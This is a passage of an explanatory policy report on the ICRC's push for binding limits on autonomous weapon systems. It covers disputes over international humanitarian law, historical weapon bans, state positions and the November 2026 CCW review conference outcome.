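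SIPRI's next report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), set out three conditions for using an autonomous weapon lawfully. Users must be able to foresee its effects reliably and limit them as IHL requires, and investigators must be able to trace what happened back to the people responsible. But the report found that IHL does not settle in general how closely people must be involved. Some experts think IHL regulates only effects, so an army may divide the work between people and machines however it likes, provided the results are lawful. Others think IHL also requires people to make the legal evaluations themselves.

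The ICRC holds the latter view, and much of its case depends on it. If only effects matter, human control is necessary only as long as it prevents unlawful harm, and a good enough machine would make it unnecessary. Two years later, after another expert workshop, SIPRI's *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023) still described the interpretation of the rules as partly unclear or disputed. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, introduces a collection of realistic scenarios that states can use to examine where autonomous weapons would have trouble complying with the law.

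### Does machine-speed war make human approval obsolete?

The military objection is that an army whose weapons need human approval to fire will lose to one whose weapons don't. Missile defence already works too fast for people to approve each shot, and other kinds of fighting may follow. Boulanin and colleagues cite "Out of the Loop", a 2013 article by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, for the related view that technology is the only limit on autonomy. They summarise this view as holding that the more sophisticated a weapon is, "the less user control will be needed during an attack".

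The objection is convincing about approving each strike, at least for missile defence, but the ICRC does not demand such approval for the weapons it would allow. It replies that people can exercise control beforehand, by deciding what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. A ship's crew does this when it switches on the missile-defence gun. Armies also have reasons of their own for wanting control, such as protecting friendly troops and keeping each attack in line with the wider strategy. Boulanin and colleagues report that several military experts told the CCW talks that commanders would always want some control over their weapons. It is harder to say whether limits set in advance are enough when armies use autonomous weapons to attack.

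Swarms make close supervision almost impossible. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people it takes to operate a group of robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. If each drone carries one payload, ten drones would need 21 people and a hundred would need 201. Few armies would accept that, since one of the main reasons to use a swarm is to save personnel. Control would therefore have to come almost entirely from limits set beforehand.

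Such limits could work for a small swarm attacking warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions also provides a precedent for limiting numbers. A weapon that releases several explosive submunitions is exempt from its ban only if it contains fewer than ten, each designed to find a single target object and to destroy or deactivate itself if it fails. But limits on each drone may not be enough to control a large swarm with emergent behaviour, and the ICRC would ban the least predictable swarms outright.

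Jamming is less of a problem for the ICRC's reply, because an enemy who cuts the radio link does not remove a time limit or boundary that the user programmed before launch, although false navigation signals might defeat a boundary. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to plan for jamming and to make the other controls stricter to compensate. But once the link is gone, nobody can call the weapon back if civilians arrive. The ICRC's 2019 report gives the example of a loitering munition that reliably attacks only one type of radar, but whose user cannot tell whether civilians are beside the radar it hits. Limits set in advance can therefore replace the radio link at sea or on an evacuated front line, but not on a long flight over inhabited country.

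Control is hardest in cities, where soldiers and civilians live and move among each other, barriers are difficult to maintain, and damage to a power station or water supply can harm people far from the strike. What a commander knew at launch can be out of date within minutes. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users in such places cannot rely on planning alone and need to supervise the weapon in real time, but high speed or jamming may prevent this. The ICRC proposes keeping autonomous weapons out of places where there are civilians. This would protect civilians, but it amounts to conceding that limits set beforehand do not give people enough control in a city.

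The rule would be hardest to defend for the active protection systems on tanks, which crews would have to switch off in towns. These systems attack only munitions, close to the vehicle and at the last moment, and the crew has no slower defence to use instead. An exception for them would fit much of the ICRC's reasoning about targets, time and area. But it would expose anyone near the tank to the blast and fragments, so states would have to decide how much risk to bystanders they would accept to protect the crew.

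## Why a binding treaty, and have states agreed to one?

The ICRC wants states to bind themselves to its limits by treaty, rather than leave each army to write them into its own manuals, partly because states disagree about what the law already requires. IHL has no rule specifically about autonomous weapons, only general rules that apply to them. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, published on 5 October 2023, António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric warned that without a specific agreement states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". For example, governments that think IHL regulates only the effects of an attack may accept a weapon that others reject.

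The ICRC doesn't think national weapon reviews solve this problem. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break the law, but each government judges its own weapons by its own reading of the law, and outsiders rarely see the result. Some states have not joined the protocol, including Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made. On 4 September 2026, as the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts was finishing a text on autonomous weapons, Turkey insisted that each state would conduct reviews under its own obligations, a UN transcript shows. A software update can also change what a weapon attacks after the review is over, and the experts could not agree on when states should review a modified weapon again.

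Some of the ICRC's proposed limits also go beyond existing law. IHL allows armies to attack enemy soldiers, and to attack a hotel while troops are lodging in it. A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons, or a rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature, would therefore need new law. The ICRC is also concerned about uses outside war. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police could use anti-personnel autonomous weapons, probably in breach of human rights law, and that armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

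### Exploding bullets, lasers and landmines

States have sometimes banned a weapon early. In the 1860s the Russian army developed a bullet that exploded on impact, for blowing up ammunition wagons, and then a version that would explode in a human body. The Russian government did not want to use the second version or let anyone else use it, so it called a conference. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, the participating powers renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams in wars among themselves. They gave up little, because an ordinary bullet already puts a soldier out of action. The rule weakened once air forces began firing small explosive rounds at aircraft. The general rule that survives bans using bullets that explode in the body against people. This history supports the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people more than its proposed limits on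 those that attack objects.

The ICRC itself cites blinding lasers as an example of early action, since states banned them in a CCW protocol in 1995, "before their use became widespread". The protocol forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The United States, Russia and China have all joined, giving up only a minor use of lasers. Autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers. They are also harder to define, since a legal sentry gun may differ from an illegal one only in its software.

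The history of landmines is less encouraging. A CCW protocol restricted mines in 1980, and states tightened it in 1996, for instance by banning anti-personnel mines that standard equipment cannot detect. The CCW decides by consensus and could not agree on a total ban, so Canada and other governments negotiated one outside it, and 122 states signed that treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Russia has since mined large parts of Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty.

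The ICRC still considers the mine ban a success, with some reason, since about 160 states remain bound by it and have destroyed tens of millions of mines. But the most powerful armies kept their mines. Autonomous weapons now resemble landmines more than they resemble blinding lasers in 1995, because armies already rely on some of them and the states with the most advanced weapons are the most reluctant to accept limits.

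### The objections

Russia holds that existing law is enough. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said Russia saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to the UN's machine transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Russia accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Austria disagreed at the same meeting, warning that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

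Russia could use the ICRC's own legal reasoning to object to a new ban, which may seem unnecessary if unpredictable autonomous weapons are already unlawful. But the experts had just failed to agree even on restating that law. Brazil complained that their final text did not recognise the existing prohibition of weapons "whose effects cannot be anticipated or limited". If every government had read the law as Brazil did, none would have had reason to object to restating it. The United States also listed the application of existing IHL among the subjects on which the group needed more time. These disagreements support the ICRC's claim that the law is unclear in practice, though they would also arise in treaty talks.

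Singapore objected that a treaty could come too early. Its delegate said many would consider a binding instrument the "gold standard", but that it would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing and using these weapons. Earlier in the meeting, New Zealand had said it expected binding rules to create common standards and a durable framework. Guterres and Spoljaric had argued in 2023 that clear red lines would benefit all states "in the current security landscape".

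A related worry is that a state that obeys the rules will have to fight one that doesn't. The ICRC's proposal reduces the law-abiding state's disadvantage by leaving many defensive weapons legal, along with some that attack tanks and radars. But that state would still give up drones that hunt soldiers without an operator, which could be most useful when the enemy is jamming radio links.

Cheating would also be hard to detect. Nobody can tell from the outside whether a drone needs an operator's approval before it strikes, so inspectors would need access to its software. Turkey has already said, according to the UN transcript, that the experts' report should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. But rules of war often work without inspectors, and the protocol on blinding lasers has none. Evidence can emerge after an attack, as it did when Ukrainian experts examined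 the computer from the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia. A duty to keep the use of autonomous weapons traceable would make such investigations easier.

Other governments prefer voluntary measures, at least for now. India wants states to exchange best practices, and the United States has proposed voluntary exchanges about how states carry out their legal duties. Such measures can be adopted quickly because unwilling states can stay out. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty states endorsed it within two years. In the CCW, where every state must agree, the experts needed three years and 30 days of formal meetings to produce a non-binding text. Switzerland and Norway would combine binding rules with guidelines, and the ICRC has long accepted that voluntary standards can complement a treaty.

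### The appeals and the votes

The 2023 appeal asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The following month, the CCW's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts only to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). States could therefore work on the language of a treaty without promising to adopt one.

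The UN General Assembly voted for action by large majorities, 152 to 4 in December 2023 and 166 to 3 a year later, though its resolutions on the subject are not binding. Russia voted against both resolutions, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said their sponsors wanted to undermine the CCW's expert group. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that in November 2025, 156 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a text urging the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiation".

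Voting for such a resolution commits a government to very little. In September 2025, only 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. By the following August the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties. Those 66 were a narrow majority, which is not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call "with even greater urgency", as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. They said that weapons technology was developing at "record speed", according to the Associated Press, and that the rules were falling further behind what it could do. There was no longer a realistic chance of concluding a treaty that year, and they now asked states to agree at the CCW's review conference in November to begin negotiations.

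### What happened to the experts' draft

In a working paper that same month, the ICRC endorsed the draft the experts were considering as a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in 2027. The ICRC particularly wanted to keep the draft's prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires. The draft also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and required states to test them in realistic and changing conditions.

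The ICRC found two serious gaps in the draft. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature, as earlier versions had. The ICRC proposed wording to fill both gaps. Its ban would cover weapons triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase taken almost directly from the Mine Ban Treaty, and any weapon whose target profile represents people in some other way.

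Neither gap was closed, and the text lost much of what the ICRC had wanted to keep. The draft had always been provisional, and an earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Austria said a few delegations demanded "partly fundamental changes" during the final week. Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretted the loss of the requirements for predictability, reliability and traceability. Norway also regretted the absence of a rule that a person must authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. According to the experts' Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, they did keep a more general requirement that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

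Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that all 128 parties accepted the result during the night of 4 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), campaigners accused leading countries of stalling.

The text does contain things the ICRC had sought for years. It affirms that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, that complying with the law requires control and human judgement, and that people cannot transfer accountability to a machine. It also gives states a shared working description of the weapons, which they had long been unable to agree on. In den Bosch explained in the UN transcript that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a weapon that selects its own targets from a general class, such as a type of vehicle, but may not cover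 one sent against a particular formation that a person has identified.

Turkey joined the consensus only after stating how it understood the text. It said that "must" in the text reflected obligations a state already had, and that the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standards. It also repeated that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

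At the September preparatory meeting, the ICRC called the lack of detailed operational guidance a "missed opportunity" but "far from a dead end". It thought the text was still good enough to start negotiations, which could settle the missing bans. Echoing Monty Python's dead parrot sketch, its delegate then said in more than a dozen ways that the experts' mandate was over, and called it an ex-mandate. The ICRC made the joke because it feared that states would simply renew the old mandate and keep talking. But a negotiation under the same consensus rule would give the governments that had removed the stronger language another chance to block it.

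### The review conference of November 2026

The main military powers arrived with different degrees of reluctance, which the UN transcript of the September meeting makes fairly clear:

- *Russia* wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and opposed new restrictions.
- The *United States* praised the experts' text but wanted more work on how existing law applies. It suggested a mandate lasting several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It did not call for a treaty.
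- *China* supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, without saying whether the rules should be binding.
- *Britain* wanted a new mandate with broad support that built on the experts' results. It did not ask for negotiations on a treaty either.
- *France* was willing to negotiate an instrument, but recognised that others might not be, and offered to work on a compromise.
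- *Germany* wanted to advance work on a "meaningful instrument" and left its legal form open.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and South Africa, among others, asked for a mandate to negotiate, and most of them explicitly wanted binding rules. Support seemed to grow during the conference, which opened on 16 November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point. The ICRC intervened again on 18 November. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it warned states not to wait any longer if they wanted to keep "meaningful human control".

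The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report, quotes the conference's president, Julien Thoni, as saying that states had agreed to launch "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. He said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". He expected the work to identify which weapons IHL could forbid and which it could regulate. Sessions are due in March and in August and September 2027.

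States have not agreed that the instrument will be a treaty. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The new mandate is still a small advance, because the experts now have to work out the instrument itself, whereas before they only had to assemble elements it might contain.

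The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the mandate "watered-down", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told AFP that the outcome was "disappointing". On 24 November, Spoljaric took the issue to the UN Security Council. In the title of her speech, the ICRC (2026) said that no weapon, technology or method of war should put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

Even if the experts recommend a binding protocol in 2028, any of the CCW's parties could still block it. If it were adopted, states would then have to ratify it. The protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years to enter into force, and at that pace a protocol adopted in late 2028 would begin to bind its first members in 2031. Supporters could try to go faster by negotiating outside the CCW, as states did with landmines, but South Africa and South Korea have warned against splitting the work between forums, and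 Russia considers other forums counterproductive. A treaty made that way could contain the bans that the ICRC wants, but several of the countries whose armies it most needs to restrain would probably not join.
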